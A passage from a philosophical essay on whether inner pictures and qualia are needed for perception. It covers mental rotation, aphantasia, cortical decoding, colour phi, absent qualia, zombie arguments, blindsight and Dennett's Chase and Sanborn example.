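He also explains why it is hard to see small details in a small image. Suppose, as an invented example, that the brain stores each position with an error of up to one unit. If two parts of an imagined cat are 40 units apart, the distance between them can be wrong by at most 2 units, or 5 per cent. If you imagine a smaller cat, with the parts only 4 units apart, the same error can reach 50 per cent. Zooming in restores the accuracy, and no inner picture has to grow larger for this to happen.

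You can try the task behind Hinton's evidence against arrays by imagining an upright equilateral triangle, then an inverted one of the same size with its tip on the middle of the first triangle's base, and counting the parallelograms. Many people find the diamond in the middle but miss two larger parallelograms, which are much easier to find in a drawing. If the image were an unorganised array of points, it should be about as easy to reorganise as the drawing. If it is a description in terms of two triangles, you would need a new description to find the parallelograms.

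The weak point of Hinton's account, as he acknowledges, is that he doesn't know why people find it easier to change an orientation gradually than to jump straight to the final one. Arrays don't explain this by themselves either. A computer can redraw a figure at a new angle in one step, so the picture theory also needs a further assumption to explain why the rotation is gradual.

In some tasks people do seem to discover new things in their images. In one example, Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) asked people to imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a J to the middle of its base. Many people then recognised an umbrella. Psychologists have argued that only pictorial representations make this possible. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, tested that claim on language models, which received the instructions as text. On 60 such items, 48 of them new,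 100 people scored an average of 2.85 out of 5. GPT-5 scored 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65, both significantly above the human average. Another model, o3, scored 3.13 when it worked in text alone and 2.77 when it had to generate and use an image at each step.

Some of these models had also learned from images, and their makers don't publish the full designs, so the study can't rule out picture-like processing inside them. The models' methods may also differ from ours. But the results weaken the argument that people must be using inner pictures because the task can't be done any other way.

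### What a map in the cortex shows

Many psychologists hoped that brain research would settle the matter. In the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring groups of cells, forming a distorted map of the field. When you look at a red stripe, for example, an elongated band of cells responds. *Cortical excitability controls the strength of mental imagery* describes studies in which activity in this region also increased when people imagined things, and in which researchers could decode what they were imagining.

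When you see a stripe, there is something roughly stripe-shaped in your head, and the shared shape makes it a little like a picture. Whether it is a middleman depends on whether later processes need that shape. Suppose a surgeon moved every cell in the map to a random place in the skull, stretching the connections so that each signal still arrived at the same cell at the same time. The stripe shape would be gone, but every later cell would receive exactly what it received before, and you would judge, remember and report the same things. The map may help to keep connections short, which would be a good reason for having one even if no later process uses its shape.

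A defender of pictures could reply that two points are near each other in the relevant sense if the brain's processes can pass easily from one to the other, whatever the physical distance between them. The surgeon leaves that kind of nearness intact. Pylyshyn objects that a theorist can give such a "functional space" any properties, so it explains nothing about scanning unless it is a real space. This objection is too harsh if we can find out independently which points the brain passes between easily. But a defender who relies on functional space has given up the claim that the brain's physical layout is evidence for the picture.

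Decoding results are also easy to misread. A decoder is a program that learns which patterns of brain activity go with which stimuli. Its success shows that the activity carries information about the stimuli, but that information need not take the form of a picture. A computer file can store a stripe as a list of numbers. Some decoders produce images that look like photographs of mental images, but Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, warn that the image generator may supply most of what we see in them. Researchers have even obtained convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by generating many and selecting the best. Zhang and colleagues compared five decoders and found that accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined images than for seen ones. They add that imagery and perception overlap strongly in general content but only weakly in detailed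 layout, where a picture theorist would most want a match.

### People who report no images

About 1 to 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, meaning they report little or no voluntary imagery. Researchers usually identify them with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which asks people to picture sixteen items and rate each from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). If mentally rotating a shape or remembering a pattern requires an image that people can report, aphantasics should do badly at these tasks.

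Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, scanned aphantasics and controls while they tried to imagine things. Decoders could use activity in the early visual cortex to identify what people in both groups were trying to imagine. But the activity appeared on both sides of the brain in aphantasics and mostly on one side in controls. The patterns for imagining something carried over to seeing it in controls but not in aphantasics. Ian Phillips, a philosopher who considers himself aphantasic, discusses these results in *Aphantasia reimagined* (2025).

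*Mind blindness decoded* (2025), a press release from UNSW, which was involved in the research, describes any images that aphantasics produce as unconscious. In *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* (2025), Scholz, Monzel and Liu object that we shouldn't call these representations imagery, because they lack the perception-like pattern that researchers usually associate with it.

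The objection seems right if we are looking for pictures. A code that differs from the code for seeing carries information about what the person is trying to imagine, but it gives us little reason to think the information takes the form of a picture.

Studies of visual memory give similar results. Weber and colleagues, in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (2024), asked strong and weak imagers to remember images over a short delay. The researchers could reconstruct the remembered images from activity in early visual cortex equally accurately in both groups, and the decoded information closely reflected how precisely people remembered. In a 2022 study by Knight and colleagues, which Phillips describes, people saw a striped patch for a quarter of a second and reported its orientation nine seconds later. The experimenters immediately covered the patch with another pattern so that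 people had no time to put the orientation into words. People with the lowest possible imagery score did as well as controls.

Aphantasics can also do mental rotation tasks. In a 2024 study by Kay, Keogh and Pearson, summarised by the Aphantasia Network, aphantasics took longer than controls but made fewer mistakes, and both groups slowed down as the angle increased. Most of the aphantasics said they had used logical rules. Nautilus' *When Logic Beats Imagination* quotes one such rule, that a stick figure facing away from you has its right hand on your right. If people who deny turning anything in their minds also take longer at larger angles, this slowdown can't by itself be a sign of a turning picture.

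Other measures do distinguish the groups. *The heart's eye* (2025) compared people with extremely vivid imagery and aphantasics as they imagined a loved one or an intimate scene. The vivid imagers' hearts sped up, while those of the aphantasics hardly changed, and the aphantasics' brain responses were smaller and briefer. Phillips collects further examples:

- When controls imagine something bright, their pupils respond as they would to light. Aphantasics' pupils don't.
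- Frightening stories make controls sweat but have almost no such effect on aphantasics, who do react to frightening pictures.
- If one eye sees a green patch and the other a red one, people see the two colours alternately. Controls who have just imagined one of the patches tend to see that one first, but aphantasics don't.

### Rival explanations of aphantasia

The simplest explanation of normal performance is that aphantasics have no images and use other strategies. Some of them clearly do. People usually remember vertical and horizontal stripes better than slanted ones, but in one memory task aphantasics showed no such difference, perhaps because they had memorised labels such as "two o'clock". Verbal labels are a less plausible explanation of Knight's results, because the patch vanished so quickly. They also don't fit the results of a letter-rotation task given to M.X., a man who had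 suddenly lost his ability to visualise. He was as accurate as controls, and Phillips reports that his brain produced an electrical signal typical of mental rotation. According to *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?*, M.X. was also accurate on a task with solid figures but almost 40 per cent slower than controls, so he may not have used the same method for both tasks.

Some philosophers think that aphantasics have unconscious images, and Matthias Michel and colleagues compare the condition to blindsight. Unconscious images would explain why aphantasics do well, but not why their pupils and skin don't react. Michel's group suggests that the aphantasics in those experiments may not have tried to form images, since the tasks didn't require any. Phillips replies that their pupils did widen when they had more objects to imagine, which suggests they were trying.

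Aphantasics may also misreport their imagery. The questionnaire leaves people to decide what counts as "vivid", and 30 per cent of those with the lowest score in one survey said they had occasional brief flashes of imagery. But Phillips points out that many aphantasics can compare their imagery in different senses. He has a good "mind's ear" and finds nothing like it in vision. Anyone who thinks Phillips is misdescribing his visual imagery has to explain why he describes his auditory imagery correctly.

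Phillips proposes instead that aphantasics usually lack images of how objects look, including their colours, but keep spatial imagery, which represents where things are in a more abstract form. Some patients with brain damage have lost one kind of imagery and kept the other. His proposal also fits a study in *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025), in which aphantasics answered questions such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. They were as accurate as other people but slower on every kind of question except spatial ones. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* describes a meta-analysis of 46 brain-imaging experiments, which found that the two kinds of imagery engage different visual pathways.

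This seems to be the best explanation so far, and it poses a problem for a theory on which people rotate shapes by turning a detailed picture of them. The explanation relies on a representation of layout, which could be one of Hinton's structural descriptions or a sparse diagram, though a diagram would still be picture-like in one respect.

The cut-out-the-middleman argument describes a system that has no inner images but insists that it does. Aphantasics don't fit this description, because they say they have no images. They may differ in other effects too. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* (2024), which compared 14 aphantasics with 16 controls, reports that the aphantasics recalled fewer visual details of their own past and felt less confident and less emotional about the memories. So aphantasia is evidence that people can do particular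 tasks without images they can report, but not that removing the images would leave everything else the same.

### When is the picture updated?

Colour phi is a good place to look for an inner picture in ordinary seeing, because the picture ought to change during the illusion. A viewer shown a red disc and then a green one in a different place seems to see a single disc move and turn green on the way. Dennett traces the illusory change to the brain's expectation that things move continuously. Once the brain has registered both discs, nothing contradicts this expectation, so the viewer judges that a single disc moved and changed colour. On this account, the brain doesn't need to make pictures of the intermediate stages, any more than a reader who finds Sherlock Holmes lifelike needs a medium in which Holmes exists.

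Frankish asks a similar question about changes that people miss. Suppose a car in a street scene on your monitor turns from red to green while the screen flickers. People often fail to notice such changes, even large ones. Has the car turned green in your inner display? If it has, you are wrong about what the display contains. If it stays red until you notice the change, the display changes only after you have reacted, so it can't be what made you react.

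His other example is looking for the pickles in the fridge. You scan the shelves and don't see the jar, then look away, look back, and see it on the middle shelf. If your inner display showed the jar the first time, it is odd that you missed it. A blank in its place would have stood out, and it is hard to see why your brain would have invented some other item to fill the space.

Frankish aims these examples at the view that we are directly acquainted with a show of qualia, and they are more effective against that view than against inner pictures. A believer in inner pictures doesn't have to say that we know everything about them. The car could turn green in an early picture without later processes picking up the change, just as you can overlook something in a photograph. The jar could also have been in the picture, or the picture could have been too indistinct to show what was on the shelf.

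Dennett once argued that a mental image can't be a picture, because you can imagine a tiger without imagining any particular number of stripes, whereas a picture of a tiger has to show a definite number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a rough sketch or a blurred photograph need not show a definite number. The same reply works for the fridge, though a description could leave out the jar more easily, by omitting that part of the shelf. These cases therefore count against a complete and up-to-date picture that we read without error, but not against rougher pictures.

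Together, the experiments make it likely that people can do much of what we call seeing in the mind's eye without a detailed picture, but they don't show that the brain never uses picture-like representations. Even a result that ruled out inner pictures would not rule out qualia, since a brain that uses structural descriptions might still have them. An aphantasic who has never pictured a tomato can still look at one, and Pylyshyn's and Hinton's arguments give her no reason to doubt that its red has a felt quality.

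## Could a quale be removed and all its effects kept?

An inner picture in the brain would share features such as shape with what the person sees, so anyone who wanted to remove it would know roughly what to look for. A quale is much harder to identify, because philosophers disagree about what kind of thing it is. In *Why a disposition to feel and then to do*, Stevan Harnad asks why we have a disposition to feel and then act, when a disposition to act would apparently have been enough. He argues that unfeeling machines can carry out the kind of information processing that underlies thought, so the feeling looks superfluous. But whether the feeling could be removed and all its effects kept depends on what the feeling is.

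### Four accounts of a quale

Functionalists say that having the felt red of the stripe in the flag's afterimage is simply being in a state with the right causes and effects. If so, you can't remove the quale and keep the effects, just as a club can't abolish the post of treasurer while someone still does everything that makes a person treasurer.

In *Qualia Disqualified*, Dennett comes close to this view. He tells Otto, an imaginary critic, that qualia are "just those complexes of dispositions", meaning all the innate and learned reactions that a colour sets off in you. In the same chapter he denies that there are any qualia. The two statements are compatible if he means that you are really talking about these reactions when you talk about your quale, and that nothing has the further private quality you think your quale has.

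Dennett imagines two teams of surgeons. While you sleep, the first team switches the wires from your cones, so that grass looks red to you in the morning. Your reactions change too. For example, if you play basketball for the Boston Celtics, who wear green, you keep passing to the players in red. A second team could undo the switch farther along the optic nerve, but this would restore both the old colours and the old reactions. To restore only the reactions, the surgeons would have to work at a point after the experience and before any reaction to it. Dennett says the brain has no such point, because signals travel along many paths at once and affect different reactions at different times.

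By the same reasoning, a surgeon could not cut out a quale before it produced its effects. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the view that the quale is the physical machinery that does the reacting, since a surgeon could in principle replace that machinery throughout the network.

On their view, the quale is whatever physical state fills the functional role in us. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, compares it to a mathematical set that plays the role of the number 3. Different sets can play this role, just as different physical states could play the role of red. He also describes Karel, a software robot that can turn left but has no basic instruction for turning right. A programmer can define "turn right" as three left turns or as seven, and programs that use the instruction will work either way. Karel would spin longer with seven, so whether every effect stays the same again depends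 on which effects we count.

Replacing the state that fills a quale's causal role would not necessarily remove the feeling. David Lewis insists in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* and its postscript that a theory of what pain is must also be a theory of how pain feels. He thought a Martian with a hydraulic mind could be in pain, because a different physical state could fill the role of pain in Martians. Someone who identifies felt red with one kind of neural activity would say instead that the quale disappears when another kind replaces it.

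If qualia are non-physical but have physical effects, removing one also removes its effect on the brain, so something else would have to produce that effect. A device could do so if the effect depended in a regular way on the brain's earlier activity and the device had enough information to work out when to produce it. But if qualia can do things that no physical process can, a physical substitute will fail.

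Epiphenomenalists hold that qualia are non-physical and cause nothing. On their view, you could remove the red quale without changing anything you do or say, but only because it was never a middleman and never contributed even to your saying that you have it. Rapaport names the philosopher Frank Jackson as a famous defender of this view and notes that Jackson later changed his mind about qualia.

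| What the quale is | What removing it means | What happens to the effects |
|---|---|---|
| The functional role | Removing the pattern of causes and effects | They cannot all stay |
| The physical state that fills the role | Replacing it with a different filler | They stay if the new filler does the same work |
| Something non-physical that causes things | Taking away one of the brain's causes | They stay only if a substitute cause is possible |
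| Something non-physical that causes nothing | Taking away something idle | They all stay |

So the proposal to remove the quale and keep its effects is incoherent on one account and trivial on another. In the other two cases, whether it succeeds depends on the replacement, but a working replacement wouldn't show that the original quale did nothing.

### The man with the machine table

Philosophers have discussed this kind of removal since the 1970s under the name "absent qualia". A creature has absent qualia if it is your functional duplicate but its states have no felt quality. Block's *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?* (1980) describes a creature that might have absent qualia.

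He starts with a machine table, which specifies what a machine will do and which state it will enter next for every combination of state and input. His small example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. If someone puts in a five-cent coin, the machine gives out nothing but enters a second state, in which another five-cent coin will buy a Coke. He then supposes that a vastly larger table describes you, and imagines a body that looks like yours on the outside but has a hollow head with a little man in it. Nerves from the sense organs light up a bank of lamps, a console of buttons controls the muscles, and the table hangs on the wall.

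The man has written "1,975" on a blackboard because that is the number of the state you are in. He recognises a pattern of lamps, looks up row 342 and column 1,975, and finds an instruction to go to state 7,651 and produce a certain output. He changes the number on the blackboard, presses the buttons, and looks at the lamps again. If you have a headache and call for aspirin, the artificial body calls for aspirin too. The man may feel fine and needn't understand English. Block asks why we should suppose the whole system has a headache.

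Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* mentions two equally outlandish examples, Block's suggestion that the population of China could be organised to work like a brain and John Searle's that water pipes could. Chalmers himself imagines replacing brain parts step by step to argue that functional duplicates in our world would have qualia. According to Joseph Levine's *Materialism and Qualia*, cases like Block's led some functionalists to identify qualia with physical states again.

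Block admits that his example proves very little. The hollow-headed body seems to lack thoughts as much as qualia, so it poses no special problem about qualia. He adds that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. He uses the example to illustrate what someone who believes in absent qualia has to accept, and to answer an argument by Sydney Shoemaker that they are impossible:

1. If absent qualia are possible, the felt quality of pain makes no difference to what pain causes.
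2. If a feature of a mental state makes no difference to what the state causes, nobody can know about that feature.
3. We do know about the felt quality of our pains.
4. Therefore absent qualia are impossible.

Shoemaker's argument should appeal to anyone who thinks that we know our qualia because they affect us. Block accepts that we know them and is willing to accept that knowledge requires a causal connection, but he rejects the first premise. He does so because, even if another creature had "ersatz pain", a state with all the causes and effects of pain but no feeling, it wouldn't follow that your pain could lose its feeling and still have the same effects.

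He supports this with the example of a hydraulic computer, which he also uses in his later work on access. An electrical computer can do the same job without any fluid, but the hydraulic one stops if you drain it. Similarly, some mousetraps have no springs, but that doesn't mean the spring does nothing in those that have one. Block thinks Shoemaker pictures qualia as something like the colours of the wires in a sealed computer, which make no difference to how it runs.

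"Makes no difference" could mean that *this* state would have the same effects if it lost the feature, or only that some *other* state without the feature could have the same effects. Block says that with the first meaning, absent qualia give us no reason to accept Shoemaker's first premise. With the second meaning, the first premise is trivially true, but the second begs the question, because it assumes that we can't know about a feature if something else could have had the same effects.

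Block's reply seems right about causation, and it applies to the middleman too. Even if all of a quale's effects could be produced without it, that wouldn't show that a quale does nothing in a brain that has one. But Block's modest claim is still enough to defeat functionalism. If a creature can be in the functional state that functionalists identify with pain and feel nothing, pain is not that state. In his 1981 reply, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, Shoemaker agrees that this is the issue.

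The remaining difficulty is that a creature with ersatz pain would be just as convinced as you are that its pain is genuine. *Phenomenal Qualities as Neurofunctional States* restates Shoemaker's argument as a conflict between absent qualia and a limited form of authority over our own feelings. It answers that you could have this authority even if your duplicate doesn't. This is possible, but then two people can form the same introspective judgements by functionally identical processes while only one of them is in a position to know that their pain is genuine.

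### From conceivable zombies to possible ones

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, notes that many people regard David Chalmers's zombie argument, which he published in 1996, as a variant of the absent-qualia argument. The duplicates in it are more exact. Block's hollow-headed body shares your functional organisation, but a zombie in Chalmers's argument is physically identical to you down to the last particle, and so is the world it lives in. The argument runs roughly as follows:

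1. We can conceive of a world that is physically identical to ours but contains no qualia.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts do not guarantee that there are qualia.
4. If physicalism is true, the physical facts guarantee everything else.
5. Therefore physicalism is false.

Most of the dispute concerns the second step. People can seem to conceive of things that turn out to be impossible, such as a largest prime number, so Chalmers requires that the description contain no contradiction that ideal reasoning would reveal. The description of water that isn't H₂O seems to meet this requirement, yet most philosophers think that water couldn't have been anything else. Chalmers replies that this misdescribes a real possibility, in which a different liquid looks and tastes like water.

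He thinks we can't redescribe the zombie world in the same way. Something can look like water without being water, but whatever feels like pain is pain. Levine's *On Leaving Out What It's Like* explains, in discussing a related argument by Saul Kripke, that the usual distinction between how a thing appears and how it is does not apply to conscious states. Illusionists will reject this, since they think our own states can seem to have felt qualities they lack.

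Some physicalists, according to a table of the main physicalist answers on the website Reducing Suffering, say that zombies are inconceivable because imagining all the functions in enough detail is already imagining consciousness. Dennett thinks that people who claim to imagine a zombie haven't imagined what they were asked to. He points out in *Consciousness Explained* that a zombie has to hold convincing conversations about itself, so the processes in its head must in some way reflect on its own acts and what they mean. On David Rosenthal's theory, a mental state is conscious if its owner has a suitable thought about it, so such a creature would count as conscious.

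Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Kearns, in *Could Daniel Dennett Be a Zombie?*, says that a brain like ours is sufficient for consciousness, so a zombie must have something else in its head, perhaps a computer. He says that if a brain state simply is your love of a melody, there is nothing further to explain about why the two go together. Chalmers would object that we can explain why H₂O is watery from how its molecules behave, whereas nobody can work out from the neurons why their activity should feel like anything. Kearns's answer rules out zombies but does not explain this.

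The third answer is that we are zombies, in the sense that we have no qualia either. Illusionists believe something close to this, although they would add that we see, suffer and care about things. Kearns accuses Dennett of implying it. He says Dennett holds that zombies have brains just like ours but no consciousness, and also that brains like ours would produce consciousness if it existed. Together, these claims imply that consciousness doesn't exist. But Dennett often discusses zombies only for the sake of argument, and he rejects an extra felt quality, whereas Kearns thinks rejecting that is rejecting consciousness.

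### One duplicate, two lessons

Chalmers and the supporters of the middleman argument describe very similar creatures. Chalmers's zombie looks at the white wall, says it sees a red stripe, and insists that no words could convey the redness. It has all the effects and no quale, as the middleman argument requires.

Chalmers and his opponents Dennett and Frankish draw opposite conclusions from the zombie. Chalmers starts from what he takes to be the fact that he has qualia. Since the zombie has none, he concludes that there must be something that physics doesn't describe. Dennett and Frankish start from the zombie's convictions. The zombie is as sure of its red quale as you are of yours, and qualia played no part in making it sure, so perhaps they played no part in making you sure either. This is a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by explaining its origin. It won't persuade someone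 who thinks we know our qualia by acquaintance, since on that view the knowledge doesn't rest on whatever causes our convictions.

The middleman argument also requires a weaker premise than Chalmers does. It requires only that some system, possibly one physically very different from you, could produce the effects in another way. An identity theorist can therefore agree that a silicon duplicate might have no qualia, while denying that a particle-for-particle duplicate could lack them.

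### Would zombies need finely tuned physics?

The physicist Adam Brownstein thinks that both sides take too much for granted when they let a zombie talk about qualia. In *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia* (2025), he asks where a zombie could have got the information. He imagines an island whose inhabitants have all been zombies from birth and have never met anyone with qualia. If qualia cause nothing, these people should still start describing the colours they experience and the unity of their minds, which he finds extremely unlikely.

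Brownstein's main argument uses the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. In its deterministic version, the exact state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time, so we can trace the motion backwards. Suppose we remove the qualia from a world in which people make statements about them, then trace the particles back to a time before there were people. He says the information in the statements must then be hidden in the exact starting positions of the particles.

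He compares this to a billiards player who pots every ball with one stroke. Traced back from the result, the stroke looks ordinary, but a slightly different one would not have potted them all. He then proposes randomly changing the particles' starting positions, within the range that quantum probabilities allow, and running the motion forwards again. He predicts that the zombies will no longer make the same statements. Because such fine tuning is improbable, he concludes that qualia must have steered the particles along the way.

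Brownstein's argument depends on several large assumptions. He assumes that qualia are non-physical, that neither the starting state nor the physical laws contain any information about them, and that physical processes are deterministic, reversible and information-conserving. His conclusion also requires a change to the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum measurement outcomes. He argues in prose and neither calculates how those probabilities would change nor reports an experiment.

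Even if we grant the physics, the test doesn't isolate qualia. Changing the starting positions might leave a world with no English, or no human beings. Sentences about qualia would then be missing, but so would recipes and football results, and nobody thinks those require qualia to affect particles. The relevant question is whether creatures with brains like ours would tend to talk about qualia, however those creatures came about. An illusionist expects that they would, because they would monitor their own states in a simplified and misleading way. The talk would then have an ordinary physical origin and require no more fine-tuning of the starting positions than eyes do.

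Brownstein's own example of a computer made of dominoes helps the illusionist here. He points out that you can shift the dominoes slightly and still get the same output, and takes this to show that such a machine isn't conscious. But such a machine could be built to output "I have qualia", and that output would be equally stable. He could reply that the builder got the idea from her own qualia, but he and the illusionist already disagree about where the idea first came from.

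Brownstein also accepts that zombies are possible and argues only that they are improbable. The middleman argument doesn't require a duplicate to arise by chance, because somebody could build one by copying the functional organisation of an existing person.

### What is missing in blindsight

Patients with blindsight might seem to provide better evidence than zombies. They say they see nothing in part of the visual field, but they can correctly guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. According to Block, some of them can also guess where a stimulus is and whether it is moving. They can tell some simple shapes apart, show some signs of distinguishing colours, and adjust their hands to fit an object they reach for. They detect finer detail farther from the point they are looking at, whereas normal vision is sharpest at that point.

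Blindsight patients lack many of the effects of seeing along with the experience, although Susan Blackmore observes in *State of the Art* that it is tempting to think of them as partial zombies. They usually guess only when an experimenter prompts them and offers a few alternatives. They don't volunteer reports about what is in the blind field or plan around it. The psychologist Anthony Marcel gives the example of a thirsty patient who doesn't reach for a glass of water there, but Block doubts that a patient could recognise a glass by blindsight.

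Confidence in correct answers is missing too. In a 2007 experiment by Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey, a patient known as GY made choices about stimuli in his blind field and then bet a small or a large sum on being right. He was right about 70 per cent of the time, when chance was 50 per cent, so he would have earned most by always betting the large sum. He did so on only about half of the trials he got right. The experimenters concluded that he didn't know when he was right. But a cautious person with a faint impression of the stimuli might bet the same way, so the bets don't show that he experienced nothing.

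People with blindsight also perform worse than people with normal sight. Fletcher reviews blindsight and similar conditions in a thesis and finds that none completely preserves the ability to tell stimuli apart. Block describes how Martha Farah used this poorer performance against Schacter's model, in which information passes through a consciousness module on its way to reasoning and report. She argued that if a patient's brain could bypass the module, we should find patients who do as well as people with normal vision, but we don't. Block answers that the module might do some of the processing, as the water does in a hydraulic computer, in which case bypassing it would make people perform worse.

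### Unconscious or only degraded?

The comparison with zombies also assumes that blindsight is unconscious, which some researchers doubt. Early critics suggested that light was scattering into the intact part of the visual field, that some visual cortex had survived, or that patients were seeing dimly. Block mentions that GY sometimes knows that something is there while claiming to see nothing, and that he then seems to have some kind of conscious sensation.

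In 2021 Ian Phillips argued that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision. Patients deny seeing, he says, because they are reluctant to describe such poor impressions as seeing. He relies on signal detection theory, which has separate measures for how well a person can distinguish a stimulus from background noise and how strong an impression must be before the person says "yes".

Someone could deny seeing almost every stimulus and still guess well, without any unconscious perception. Suppose, as an invented example, that the strength of a person's impressions varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 when there is no stimulus and 1 when there is. A cautious person who says "I saw something" only if the impression exceeds 2.5 will say it on about 7 per cent of the trials with a stimulus. If the same person has to choose which of two intervals contained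 the stimulus, and picks the one with the stronger impression, they will be right about 76 per cent of the time.

If caution were the whole explanation, a measure of sensitivity that allows for caution should give the same result in both tasks. In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY was more sensitive when he had to choose between two intervals than when he had to say "yes" or "no". People with normal sight looking at faint stimuli did not show this difference. Phillips suggests that GY's standard for saying "yes" is unstable, which would lower his measured sensitivity in the yes-or-no task. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied that some patients may have some awareness of some stimuli, but that in other cases awareness is clearly more impaired than the ability to discriminate. They also argued that a change in the standard for saying "yes" can itself be a change in perception.

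The dispute is still open, but on neither side's view is the quale gone while all its effects remain. Some experience remains if Phillips is right, and many of the effects are lost if his critics are.

### Superblindsight and prosthetic vision

Block therefore imagines a patient who gets some of the missing effects back. In "superblindsight", the patient learns to prompt himself, and information about his blind field simply pops into his thoughts. He might say that there is a horizontal line on the left but that he doesn't see it. Block compares this to the way some people just know what time it is. The patient can reason from the information and act on it, so it is access conscious, but he says that having it is nothing like seeing.

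No one has clearly found a patient who lost a quale but kept all its effects. A monkey called Helen, who had lost nearly all her visual cortex, sometimes moved around fairly normally without prompting. But some of the cortex was left, so she may still have been consciously seeing.

Dennett responds by adding more of the effects of normal sight. Real Sciences' *Dismantling the witness protection program*, a summary of a chapter in *Consciousness Explained*, describes his view that blindsight patients could strengthen their connection to what is in the blind field as their guesses improve with practice, much as wine tasters learn to notice more. Dennett thinks Block's patient seems not to see because he gets so little information, perhaps only that there is an X and not an O. If the patient could also follow the X as it moved, say where its red was slightly darker, find it beautiful, and pick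 it out unprompted from a crowded scene, it would be much harder to believe that he saw nothing.

Dennett discusses a real device that suggests how this might work. In the 1970s Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues gave blind people a small camera that drove a grid of vibrating points on their skin. After practice, they stopped paying attention to the tingles and perceived objects in front of them. When someone zoomed the lens in without warning, a wearer ducked as if something were rushing at him, although the grid was on his back. Dennett asks what such prosthetic vision still lacks, apart from more information. He thinks that if we improved the device until its wearer had all the discriminations, associations and reactions that go with sight, we would have restored everything that deserves to be called seeing.

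Block's description of superblindsight relies on the patient's word that he doesn't see. The missing effects include the sincere report "I see a red X", and once that effect is restored, the patient's word counts against Block. A believer in qualia can still say that the felt red is missing, but can no longer cite the patient's report as evidence.

If the quale is a physical state that normally produces these effects, the years of practice in Dennett's example might restore the effects by changing the brain so that this state occurs again. The patient who regained all the effects would then really see red, because he would have the quale again.

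## Could you tell from the inside whether you had qualia or only the illusion of them?

Even if nobody else could tell from a recovered blindsight patient's words whether the felt red was missing, it may seem that he could find out by attending to his own experience. If you try this with the stripe in the flag's afterimage, you will almost certainly conclude that the felt red is there.

### The first-person test

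When you carry out the check, your attention moves from the wall to your experience of the wall, and you judge, for example, that there is a felt redness. Seeing the stripe caused this introspective judgement, so the judgement is a downstream effect. But the system without qualia has, by hypothesis, all the same downstream effects, so it also judges that there is a felt redness when it attends to its own states. The check therefore gives the answer "yes" in both cases.

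Checking more carefully doesn't help, because it only leads to a more careful judgement, which the duplicate makes too. The duplicate also reacts as you do when asked to check again.

In ordinary perception, we can get around this difficulty. If you suspect that a straight stick only looks bent in water, you can run a finger along it or take it out. Frankish cites Derk Pereboom, who has developed his own version of illusionism, for the point that we can't check introspection by changing our vantage point or using an instrument. The closest we can come is to examine the brain from outside, and Frankish thinks this counts against introspection because the felt qualities don't show up there.

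A little probability theory makes the problem precise. Suppose that before checking you give a probability p to the hypothesis that you have qualia. If a system with qualia is certain to answer "yes", and a duplicate without them is equally certain to, then after the check the probability is

p × 1 / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1) = p.

Answering "yes" when asked whether you have qualia doesn't make it more likely that you do, because a functional duplicate without qualia would give the same answer. If duplicates without qualia answered "yes" only a tenth of the time, your answer would raise a starting probability of 50 per cent to about 91 per cent, but then they wouldn't be duplicates. This calculation assumes that your judgement is your only evidence. Many realists would say that your evidence also includes the redness itself, which the duplicate lacks, so the conclusion depends largely on whether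 they are right.

It is also less clear than it seems what the check is supposed to find. The philosopher Pete Mandik doubts that people outside philosophy departments find anything strange when they look inward, since most would call their experiences mundane. Frankish replies that people reliably judge that they have felt qualities once they have learned the concept, for instance by wondering where the colour of an afterimage is. He compares this to the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle that misleads only people who already have some grasp of probability. If he is right, the answer "yes, I have qualia" depends partly on what you have learned, not only on what you found when you looked inward.

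### Chase and Sanborn

Dennett argues in *Quining Qualia* that you couldn't tell from the inside whether your qualia had changed, so looking for a change may be no better a test than asking whether you have any. One operation would make grass look red overnight by switching your early colour signals. Another would alter only the links to memory that you use to compare today's colours with yesterday's, so your qualia would stay the same and only your reactions to them would change. You would be equally astonished after either operation, and you couldn't tell from your experience which one you had had.

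Dennett's more realistic example concerns two tasters who help to keep the flavour of Maxwell House coffee constant. After six years, Mr Chase admits that he no longer likes the coffee. He says it tastes the same as when he arrived, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and doesn't enjoy that taste any more. Mr Sanborn has stopped liking it too, but he says it no longer tastes the same to him. He still thinks the old taste is the best a coffee can have, and he concludes that something must have gone wrong with his taste buds or the machinery behind them.

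If Chase and Sanborn are right about themselves, Chase still has the same quale but judges it by new standards, while Sanborn has lost his old quale without changing his standards. But either could be wrong. Chase's quale may have drifted too slowly for him to notice. Sanborn may misremember the old taste, much as people misremember the size of their childhood desks because their standard of size has grown with them. Or each man's quale and standards may both have changed a little.

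Dennett allows that outside evidence could help in extreme cases. If Chase can't recognise a coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes after his first sip, we shouldn't trust him about a taste from six years ago. An abnormality early in the pathway from Sanborn's tongue would support Sanborn. But the men's behaviour always depends on both how the coffee tastes to them and how they respond to that taste, so the tests can't separate small changes in one from small changes in the other. The men can't separate them by their own judgement either. Dennett compares Chase to someone who feels feverish but hasn't calibrated his sense of his own temperature.

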